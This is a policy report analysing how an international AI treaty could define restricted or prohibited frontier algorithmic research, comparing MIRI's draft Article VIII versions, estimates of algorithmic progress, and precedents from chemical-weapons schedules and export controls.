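# Defining prohibited categories of frontier AI algorithmic research in a treaty

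## What algorithmic research is and why a treaty might restrict it

Algorithmic research is work on the methods people use to build, train and run AI systems, rather than on supplying more chips or data. Examples include a new neural network design, a better way to clean training text, and a technique that lets the same chips finish sooner. Several groups have proposed international agreements to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems ("frontier" systems) until developers can build them safely. These proposals tend to start with chips, which are bulky, expensive and possible to count. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that chip controls would not be enough, because progress would continue through better algorithms and data. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have drafted an agreement of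 this kind and produced much of the writing on the subject. An agreement that restricts research as well as chips has to specify which research it forbids.

### Compute, data and algorithms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to frontier progress: compute, data and algorithms.

Compute is the hardware and supporting infrastructure on which developers train and run models. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A convenient unit for hardware speed is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. A thousand H100s running for a month at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 10^24 FLOP, which would take a hundred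 H100s ten months at the same rate per chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group last updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

Data means text, images and, increasingly, output from other AI models. The line between data and algorithms is blurry. A laboratory that learns to filter web pages better has done research, even though the result is a better dataset. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be improvement in data. A treaty that covered network designs but not data methods could therefore miss a large part of its target, so data methods belong with algorithmic research.

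### The kinds of work involved

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two openly released language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and sorts them into six groups. All 36 concern pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Including work done after pre-training brings the total to eight groups.

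- Architecture research changes how the parts of a network connect. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, sends each piece of text through only some of its network. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, credit that idea with roughly a twofold saving in computation.
- Optimiser research concerns the rule that turns a model's errors into changes in its parameters.
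- Data methods settle what the model learns from: which text to keep, in what mixture, and how to cut it into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, also belongs here. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute.
- Scaling-law research measures how performance depends on model size, data and compute, so that a developer can divide a budget sensibly before a large run.
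- Hardware-efficiency work gets the same or nearly the same mathematics out of a chip in less time or less memory.
- Distributed training spreads one run over many chips and, at the far end of the field, over separate sites with slow connections between them.
- Post-training methods change a model after pre-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm.
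- Inference methods improve what a finished model does when it runs, by letting it work longer on a problem or giving it tools.

The last kind needs no new training run. Distributed training poses a different problem because it affects whether inspectors can find a run, regardless of its effect on the model.

### Why a limit on training compute wears away

A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which training runs are monitored or forbidden under an agreement. It is fairly easy for inspectors to check because a very large run needs a very large cluster of chips. But the threshold stays fixed while developers get better results from the same amount of computation. Algorithmic progress here means the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a run of *T* FLOP can do what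 once took *T* × *r*^*t* FLOP.

If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, after five years it has fallen by a factor of 3^5, or 243. A run of 10^24 FLOP then does what once took about 2.4 × 10^26, and a thousand H100s can do in a month what once took 243,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar calculation over two years, where a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. Chip performance per dollar also improves, by around 1.3 times a year on that paper's figure, so the cost of a given result falls faster than the FLOP it requires.

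*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two consequences of algorithmic progress. First, training runs below the threshold become able to produce dangerous models, so governments have to lower it. Later, clusters too small for anyone to have registered can also produce them, and lowering the threshold no longer helps unless inspectors also track smaller and smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics card were enough, Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible. Governments also cannot easily undo algorithmic progress, because a method that many people know stays known; Barnett classes continued progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. The paper leaves the exact scope of research restrictions open but argues that a restraint lasting more than a few months would likely need some.

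Restricted research means any research that an agreement regulates. It consists of controlled research, which is allowed under monitoring, and prohibited research, which nobody may carry out.

### How fast the computation falls

How urgent this is depends on *r*, and estimates of it vary widely. Barnett's August 2026 paper gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

The low end comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted equations to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard text-prediction tests, to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and datasets. The compute required for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute required fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

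The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. It uses a simpler method: for each score level on an index of benchmarks, it finds every model that reached that score with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through those models over time. The median slope across score levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. The post's overall guess is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI reviewed the same literature and estimates about 10×, with an interval from 2× to 50×.

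Some of the gap exists because Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training and stopped in 2023, before the first reasoning models, whereas the later estimates include some gains from post-training.

The two ends also measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute, from progress at the frontier, which is how much the best systems would improve through better algorithms. Catch-up can be faster because followers can copy methods and distil from the leader's model. Negotiators can use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon small runs could reproduce the strongest models that existed when the agreement began. The rate probably overstates how quickly small runs could go beyond those models, since by then there would be no stronger model to learn from.

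The data is also thin. At one score level, the MIRI method implies that the training compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of a more extreme case, a fall of 5^12 (about 244 million) times a year, because GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. One critic in the comments on the MIRI post took this spread as proof that the method is unreliable, and suspected that two models trained with a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. A rerun without them lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median deserves more trust than the headline figure.

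A more basic doubt is whether progress should be measured against time. Some methods save more compute at larger scale, so rapid growth in compute looks like rapid invention. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four efficiency estimates. Three lie between about 2.5 and 3.2 times a year, while the fourth, which leaves out the scale-dependent gains, is only about 9 per cent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical blog post from February 2026, estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or 30 per cent a year, excluding the transformer and one corrected scaling recipe. It sorts the rest into better data, hardware tuning that must eventually reach a limit, longer context windows and changes that do not translate into efficiency.

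Suppose negotiators judge that danger begins at some number of FLOP and set the threshold ten times lower, to be safe. The table shows how long that margin would last at each rate.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Fall over five years | Tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core learning algorithm only | 1.3× | 3.7× | almost 9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3× | 243× | 25 months |
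| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 100,000× | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | about 1 million× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | about 780 million× | 7 months |

The bottom of the third column is less reliable than the last column, because a rate measured over two years is weak evidence for the rate over five. The top row would give a treaty plenty of time, but it leaves out data and post-training, both of which a developer would use to get under a threshold.

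Nobody has measured any of these rates under a cap on compute, so it is unclear whether they would hold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that estimates of the returns to AI research come from a period of rapid growth in compute and may credit software with gains that only the extra compute made possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an extreme model in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms. But it adds that developers under a lasting constraint might turn to algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This kind of progress would undermine a compute threshold the most, because it would make runs below the threshold more capable. AI systems that do the research themselves could also speed up algorithmic progress. On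 balance, a cap would probably slow the erosion of the threshold somewhat, but it would be rash to design a treaty on the assumption that the erosion would stop.

### Four test cases

This report tests every definition against four past advances: a new architecture, an efficiency method, a scaling recipe and a post-training method.

The transformer is the architecture behind almost all current language models. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in a 2017 paper on machine translation. The usual networks for text at the time, above all the LSTM (long short-term memory), read a sentence one word at a time, which made it hard to spread the work over many processors. A transformer processes all the positions in a training text at once. It uses an operation called attention to compute how much weight each token should give every other token, and combines their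 contents accordingly. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at 2017 compute budgets, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer for the same result, and that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention in 2022. It computes attention faster without changing the result. A text of *n* tokens gives an *n* × *n* table of weights, so doubling the length quadruples the table's size. The standard code wrote the whole table to the chip's main memory and read it back, which left the processor waiting much of the time. FlashAttention splits the calculation into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory beside the processor, and never stores the full table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that some training setups ran three times as fast. The number of FLOP rises slightly, because the method recalculates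 some values instead of storing them. A threshold in FLOP would therefore not capture the gain, even though a cluster of fixed size would finish more training in a month.

The Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, describes how to divide training compute between model size and data. The compute for a training run is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, so with a fixed *C*, a bigger model means less data. Under an earlier law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter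 Gopher with about the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues trace Kaplan's error partly to experiments on models that were too small, and put the gain from correcting it below tenfold across much of the range that developers use. The advance is a finding about proportions that can be stated in one sentence and involves almost no new code.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model to work through a problem before it answers. Earlier models tended to do badly on problems with many steps. The model writes out long attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first models of this type, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 without describing the method in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025 with its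 model R1. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 for models without such training. It is debatable whether this counts as efficiency. Epoch AI cites an estimate of a roughly tenfold gain on two benchmarks from early reasoning models, while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes the method among changes that efficiency does not really capture. Reasoning models also use more computation each time they run, which can offset savings in training.

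### Five questions for any definition

The same five questions apply to every way of drawing the line.

1. Can a researcher know in advance which side of the line a project is on? Scher expects that penalties could include prison, and people facing prison are owed a rule they can apply before they start. Research makes this difficult, because the outcome is what the researcher is trying to find out. The team behind the transformer was working on translation.

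2. Does the definition catch what matters? A definition that misses dangerous research is under-inclusive. All four test cases let developers get more from their chips, so a definition that lets all four through would do little to protect a threshold. It is less obvious that a good one must catch every one of them.

3. Does it spare the rest? Over-inclusion is the opposite error, catching harmless research. Faster code for multiplying matrices helps weather forecasters as well as AI companies, and a rule that takes in both will cost more and win fewer signatures.

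4. Can others check it? Rival governments will not take each other's word. Scher catalogues 28 possible means of verification, among them whistleblowers, resident auditors and AI systems that review a laboratory's code. An auditor still needs something observable to compare with the rule, and a number of chips is easier to observe than a researcher's reasons.

5. Does it last as methods change? Negotiators who finished a list of dangerous techniques in August 2024 would have had about a month before OpenAI released o1-preview. Whether their list already covered it would have depended on how broadly they had written the entry for reinforcement learning.

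## The treaty texts drafted so far

Few people have tried to write a limit on AI research in treaty language. The most detailed attempt is Article VIII of a draft agreement from MIRI, which has two versions that set different limits. An older draft by other authors has a short and very broad definition.

### A definition without a prohibition

The older draft would cap training compute worldwide, prohibiting AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulating those trained with more than 10^21 FLOP. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that makes AI more capable or reduces the compute, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI systems.

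All four test cases meet this definition. FlashAttention does so by saving time. A cheaper way to label training images would also qualify if it cut the cost of advanced systems. The definition's breadth does no harm because none of the treaty's obligations uses the term. Governments would instead review the main threshold at least once a year and could lower it as methods improve. Barnett described the limits of this approach.

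As a prohibition, the definition would also be hard to apply in advance, since it depends on how the research turns out.

### Article VIII in the book version

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters call it an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law. The treaty would prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

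*Article VIII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft lists five kinds of restricted research, and a project needs to fit only one of them:

1. improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use";
2. distributed or decentralised training methods, and training methods optimised for consumer hardware;
3. AI paradigms beyond machine learning;
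4. advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components;
5. the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The first item has no minimum, so a saving of one per cent counts. The word "frontier" does little to narrow it either. A separate article defines the methods as the broad set used in AI development, including architectures, optimisers, tokenisers, data curation, data generation, ways of spreading work over chips, and training algorithms. The definition doesn't mention model size, so a student who finds a better optimiser on a small network has probably done restricted research.

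The definition excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. It would also exclude most software that gives a finished model tools or lets it work longer on a problem. Developers could therefore keep improving what existing models can do, as long as they did not retrain them.

The third item is wider still. The drafters included it because a different approach to AI might need far less computation than current methods, and a training threshold would then offer no protection. But the treaty does not define machine learning. Read literally, the item covers logic-based planning and automated theorem proving, decades-old fields that predate machine learning's dominance of AI research.

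All four test cases fall under the first item. The transformer is an architecture, reinforcement learning appears in the definition by name, and FlashAttention improves efficiency. The Chinchilla law is the weakest fit because it is a finding about proportions and not quite a method, but the list of methods is open-ended and the finding makes training more efficient. The book version therefore misses very little research on training methods. It is also fairly clear, since researchers trying to make AI training better can assume that the rule applies to them, but it covers most of the academic field.

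This version still has one gap, which is that the article sets no baseline for judging what counts as an improvement. If an academic rediscovers a method that a company already uses in secret, the academic has advanced public knowledge without improving on the methods behind frontier models.

### How the report narrowed it

In November 2025 MIRI's researchers published a revised text for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They describe restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but necessary here. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible and hope for negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI.

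| Subject | Book version | Report version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening test | Any research on the list | Only research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
| Training methods | Any gain in capability or efficiency | "Significantly" higher capabilities or "dramatically" less compute, for general-purpose systems |
| Distributed training | All methods | Methods that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities |
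| Consumer hardware | Training methods optimised for it | No mention; instead, methods "specifically optimized to evade" the training thresholds |
| Other AI paradigms | All research | Same words |
| Chip design and fabrication | All advances | Same words |
| Specific applications | No exemption in this article | Permitted if they do not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The book's treaty already used the phrase "materially advance toward ASI" in Article I, as part of a general duty on governments. The report makes it part of the test for each piece of research, so somebody has to judge whether a given project is a material step toward a system that nobody has built, and Article VIII includes no scale for judging this.

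The text also gives no figure for "significantly" or "dramatically". A long series of small gains is the most likely to escape the prohibition. Twenty-three improvements that each make training 5 per cent more efficient add up to a threefold gain, roughly a year's progress on Ho and colleagues' estimate, and no one would call any of them dramatic. This matters because Scher and colleagues name three dangers from continued research: the steady threefold fall each year in the compute needed for training, sudden jumps such as the transformer, and new paradigms that need little compute. Their wording on efficiency suits the sudden jumps but does much less about the steady fall, which they list first.

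Some of the narrowing may be accidental. The book version covers a training method whose only benefit is a model that costs less to run, but the report's clause does not. The report's clause also drops the defined term that covered data curation and data generation, so it is no longer clear whether a better filter for web pages counts as a method "for training general-purpose AI systems". The phrase "such systems", in the passage about cutting the compute required to develop them, is also ambiguous. It most naturally means general-purpose systems. If it means superintelligent ones, nobody can measure the reduction, because there is no existing compute requirement to compare with.

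The drafters' notes on the article fit the older wording better than the new, and were probably carried over from it. According to the notes, a ban would have to cover *all* research that *might* make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including advances in inference. The drafters also explain why the agreement uses the terms "development, deployment, or use", which appear in the book's article but were dropped from the report's. A court that consulted the notes would find support for a much broader reading than the article itself suggests.

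The report also leaves unclear how the opening test relates to the list. It restricts "only" research that passes the test, then states that restricted research "includes" the items listed. A modest improvement in chip design is on the list but may not materially advance anything, so whether it is restricted depends on whether listed items must also pass the test.

The third item is similarly uncertain. The article lists paradigms beyond machine learning without qualification, but elsewhere in the report Scher and colleagues write that the restrictions "may eventually expand" to other paradigms, such as brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms, if these seem likely to lead to ASI. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement omits the item from its account of Article VIII. Restricting other paradigms only if they seem likely to lead to ASI is easier to defend, since it would not restrict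 theorem provers.

The exemption for specific applications appears in two forms. The first paragraph exempts research on applications such as medical diagnosis if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities "toward ASI levels". The second paragraph permits such research if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, with no mention of ASI. A diagnostic project that made models slightly better at general reasoning, but left them far below ASI, might therefore be exempt under the first paragraph but not the second.

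Under this version the four test cases become uncertain:

- Reinforcement learning for reasoning has the strongest claim to be restricted, as a training method that made general-purpose models much better at hard problems.
- The transformer depends on the estimate. Scher and colleagues cite a 7.2-fold saving from Ho and colleagues, or about two years of progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with the LSTM gives 77-fold. Its inventors could also have pointed to the exemption, since translation was a specific application.
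- The Chinchilla law saved less than tenfold across much of the range that developers use, which may or may not be dramatic.
- FlashAttention turns on the meaning of "computational resources". It uses slightly more FLOP, but in some setups only a third of the chip time.

Neither version gives a criterion for separating controlled research from prohibited research (which the drafts call "banned"), the distinction that matters most to a researcher. Both leave that decision to the research controls body, which may also revise the categories. Someone who reads Article VIII closely might work out that a project is restricted, but not whether it would be monitored or punishable by prison.

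### Research that would undermine verification

Both versions also restrict some research because it would help people evade inspection, even if it would not make any AI system more capable. This restriction follows from the agreement's rules on chips, which would require governments to declare and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the limit above which the agreement prohibits training. Small clusters can therefore go undeclared and unmonitored without much risk, provided they stay separate.

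Decentralised training would remove that protection. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, linked with no loss of speed, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Linking them would still break the rules, because the book's treaty counts chips that share a workload over a network as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to find a hundred inconspicuous sites instead of one large one. Slow connections between sites make such a run difficult, and research on decentralised training aims to overcome this problem.

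The book version therefore restricts all distributed training methods. Taken literally, this includes the routine engineering that spreads a training run over the chips in one data centre. The book version also restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware, such as a technique for adapting a small model on a gaming card.

The report's narrower clause has the opposite weakness. Part of it depends on whether a method "would enable ASI development" at unmonitored sites, and no one can answer that for a particular way of compressing data between machines. The other part, on methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, depends on the designers' intent. If a company developed a method for training across several sites because no single site had enough electricity, that method would hide a training run just as well as one designed for that purpose.

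Research on training across separate sites still looks easier to define than progress toward ASI, because the treaty already contains relevant numbers. In the book version, machines in different places can count as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. A future draft could restrict methods for training across sites whose connections fall below that threshold. Such a clause would cover some harmless work, but an engineer could tell in advance whether it applied.

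Chip research comes under the same heading. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them is easier to conceal. Tracking new chips also depends on few companies being able to make them, and Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. A simpler way to make AI chips could create an unmonitored supply. Neither version sets a minimum for these items, and some of the same processes make smartphone chips, so the clause on fabrication could apply well beyond AI. MIRI's position on this may have softened. In June 2026 Scher listed chip design only as something an agreement would "potentially" restrict, and wrote that it "may be desirable" to prohibit research that endangers verification, giving decentralised training as the example.

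### Funding, teaching and publishing

Both versions forbid governments from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research. This includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, and supplying controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues explain the long list with the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that happens on its territory.

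The clause applies only to prohibited research, so it does not stop anyone from teaching or publishing controlled research. But it still makes a precise definition more important, because journal editors, lecturers and funders would need to know how the research controls body had classified a result. A single remark at a seminar can be enough to share a result, as it would be for the Chinchilla law.

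Scher and colleagues expect some people to make restricted discoveries by accident, and Article IX would have each government set up a secure way to report and contain them. As a precedent for controlling knowledge, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about nuclear weapons by default, even when a private company produces it. The subject of that law is easier to define, since it covers atomic weapons and the production and use of fissionable material. AI research has no equivalent of uranium, and a better training method may look like any other applied mathematics.

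### Drafts from 2026

MIRI's *Summary* repeats the report's clause on training methods unchanged. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) also published the agreement in conference proceedings in July, warning that new development methods could make it less effective.

Two American proposals from later in the year concentrate on AI systems. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the first, his and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems, with up to 20 years in prison for violations, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules in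 place. The sponsors' summary does not distinguish research from other development. If the pause extends to experiments with better methods, regulators will face the same question as Article VIII's drafters.

The second proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because a rule of this type applies to systems, it would normally affect a new optimiser only after somebody had used the optimiser to build a system, and by then the method could be public.

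### What the drafters leave open

In late 2025 a reader summed up Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty as having a committee decide what counts as research toward general AI and then banning that research, and asked for a workable category. One of the drafters replied that the team did not have good answers about the details and might spend a couple of months on them as a next project.

Scher's paper of June 2026 covers verification and leaves the choice of what to restrict out of scope, but it identifies several ways that choice would affect inspectors. Scher calls the downstream effects of research inherently difficult to predict, which is a problem for a text that depends on what research "would" do. If an agreement prohibited all new training, monitors could focus on distinguishing training from the ordinary running of models. Scher expects most realistic definitions to be harder than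 that to enforce by monitoring chip activity.

Improvements in data are another problem because they are hard to define and detect. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated data a developer may use, which models may generate it, or which subjects it may cover. Inspectors could check these limits more easily than they could judge whether one dataset is better than another. But a laboratory could follow them all and still get a stronger model by choosing more carefully which web pages to train on.

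## Definitions that list techniques

Under Article VIII, researchers must predict what their work "would" do. If negotiators attach an annex naming the forbidden techniques, anyone planning a project can check the list instead. MIRI's drafts have no such annex, but the book version's definition of frontier methods could provide the headings for one.

### Wording an entry

An entry has to describe a method well enough for researchers and inspectors to recognise it. Governments have decades of practice at this from export controls, where an entry often combines a technical description with a numerical limit and some exceptions.

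The mixture-of-experts model is a convenient method to try this on. In the usual version, a layer contains many small "expert" networks and a router, which scores the experts for each token and passes the token to the best few. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts in most layers, and the router picks eight. A narrow entry might read:

> Training a transformer language model in which a learned router sends each token to no more than eight expert networks in a layer.

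This definition clearly covers DeepSeek-V3, but not a model that uses nine experts or one that assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule. Researchers at Facebook found in 2021 that a fixed rule could compete with a learned router. In a version that Google researchers published in 2022, the experts choose the tokens, so one token may go to ten experts and another to none. A developer could switch to any of these designs and keep most of the saving in computation.

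A broad entry might read:

> Training any machine-learning model that uses only some of its parameters to process a given input.

This definition covers all of those variants, but also much else. A decision tree, which banks have long used to score loan applications, follows only one branch for each application. Almost every language model, however small, stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and looks up only the rows for tokens that appear in the text, so even a student's first language model would count as restricted research.

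Drafters could limit the broad wording to language models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, which would exempt the bank and the student. But nearly all language models look up rows in this way, so the description of the technique would add almost nothing to the compute threshold.

Somebody also has to keep the annex current, and MIRI's drafts would give that job to the research controls body. Updating such lists is slow under older treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council has 90 days to consider a change to the lists, member states have another 90 days to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days later. The process takes about a year if nobody objects and each stage takes its full time. In a year, the computation needed for a given AI result falls roughly threefold by Ho and colleagues' estimate, and tenfold by Epoch AI's.

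### How methods escape a list

The most obvious gap in a list of techniques is any method invented after the negotiators finish. Secrecy can also keep existing methods off the list. Even after OpenAI released o1-preview, an outside drafter would have known too little about its training to write an accurate entry. Laboratories know the most about unpublished methods, and they would have to volunteer them for the list.

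Variants make even well-known methods hard to define in a list. Zhang (2026), in *Transformer 架构还能咋改？*, reports on two changes to the transformer from Yan Junchi's team in China that save a third of training compute. University groups often look for such design changes because they cannot afford to add parameters and data. An annex that described the 2017 transformer in detail might well miss both changes, while one that covered all transformers would also forbid work on the models that the team started from.

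A developer can also rewrite a method so that it computes the same results in a different way. Attention works with three tables of numbers, *Q*, *K* and *V*, each with *n* rows (one per token) and *d* columns. A simplified form of attention, which leaves out the step that normalises the weights, computes (*QK*ᵀ)*V*. Here *QK*ᵀ is the *n* × *n* table of weights between tokens, and the calculation takes about 2*n*²*d* multiplications. Moving the brackets gives *Q*(*K*ᵀ*V*), which has the same value but takes about 2*nd*² multiplications and never produces the table of weights. For a text of 100,000 tokens with *d* = 128, that is about 780 times less work. An entry on "computing a weight for every pair of tokens" would cover only the slower version. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues used this kind of regrouping to run a modified transformer as a recurrent network, the type of network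 that the transformer had displaced.

Drafters could respond by defining a method by its output, regardless of how the program computes it. This works for the example above but fails for FlashAttention. FlashAttention produces the same output as ordinary attention, so an entry of this type could not prohibit one without prohibiting the other.

Combinations of techniques are even harder to list. The transformer combined attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added to a recurrent translation network in 2014, with residual connections (2015) and layer normalisation (2016), two techniques that make deep networks easier to train. A list that permitted each part would have to forbid the combination separately. The 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue alone make 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three, most of them probably useless.

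Finally, publishing the list could help the people it is meant to stop. According to Scher, industry practitioners report that many ideas which do well in small experiments scale poorly. Much of a laboratory's advantage therefore lies in knowing which ideas work at scale, and listing an idea in the treaty would confirm that it does. An accurate entry for reinforcement learning for reasoning in September 2024 would have given everyone an outline of the method four months before DeepSeek published it. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. Governments could keep the list confidential, but it would then lose its main advantage, which is that researchers can look up what is prohibited.

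### The test cases, one year earlier

The entries below are guesses at what well-informed negotiators would have listed in an annex written in the year before each of the four advances appeared. The guesses are based on what researchers were working on at the time.

| Test case | Date of list | Likely entry | Result | Effect of a broader entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2016 | Recurrent networks with attention | Missed, because it has no recurrence | "Networks with attention" also covers image captioning and speech recognition |
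| FlashAttention | 2021 | Approximations that make attention cheaper | Missed, because it is exact | "Faster code for attention" covers routine engineering on every new chip |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2021 | Studies of how to divide compute between model size and data | Caught | None needed |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2023 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Missed where a program checks the answers | "Reinforcement learning on language models" covers training chatbots to refuse harmful requests |

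Of these, the list would cover only the Chinchilla law, because Kaplan and colleagues had already made scaling laws a recognised subject. The entry would restrict the study but have little effect on the use of its result, because a developer who learned the result would train a smaller model on more text, with ordinary code. An entry that forbade this would have to state the ratio that the study discovered, about 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla.

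The last row is the most debatable. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a model could improve by training on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. A drafter who thought this would matter could have written an entry that covered o1-preview. But dozens of other ideas looked about as promising, and an annex listing all of them would have covered much of the field.

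### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a list with a general rule. Its three schedules list toxic chemicals and their ingredients, with the strictest controls on those that have little or no use except as weapons. Companies that handle scheduled chemicals above certain quantities must declare them and may face inspections. Some entries cover whole families of chemicals. The entry that includes sarin covers every compound with a given chemical core and side groups within stated limits, including compounds nobody has made.

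The convention defines chemical weapons in Article II, not in the schedules. Any toxic chemical or ingredient counts as one unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This is called the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies and industry use it in enormous quantities, but dropping it on a Syrian town still violates the convention.

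The criterion also covered the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret from the 1970s. One of those chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, published formulas in a book in 2008. A leaked cable shows that the United States told its diplomats the following year not to start conversations about the book. Governments may have had several motives for staying quiet, but adding the agents to the schedules would have drawn attention to them. Member states agreed to add them only in November 2019, after attackers had used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The additions took effect in June 2020 and were the first since the convention came into force. Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal, but the rules on declaring and inspecting scheduled chemicals had not applied to them until then.

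An AI annex would be harder to write than the chemical schedules, even for equally skilled drafters, because programmers can write one training method in many ways, as the example of the moved brackets showed. Chemists can tell whether a compound belongs to a family because a laboratory can measure its structure.

The backstop would also be harder to copy. Poisoning people and disinfecting water are plainly different purposes, but a company that wants a better hospital assistant and one that wants superintelligence may both be trying to make a general model more capable, and may use the same method.

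### Intrusion software

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty governments agree on common export controls for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 it added an entry on "intrusion software", after reports that companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. Scher considers this entry the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

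The definition required intrusion software to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution so that it would run instructions from outside. The entry controlled the systems for producing, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

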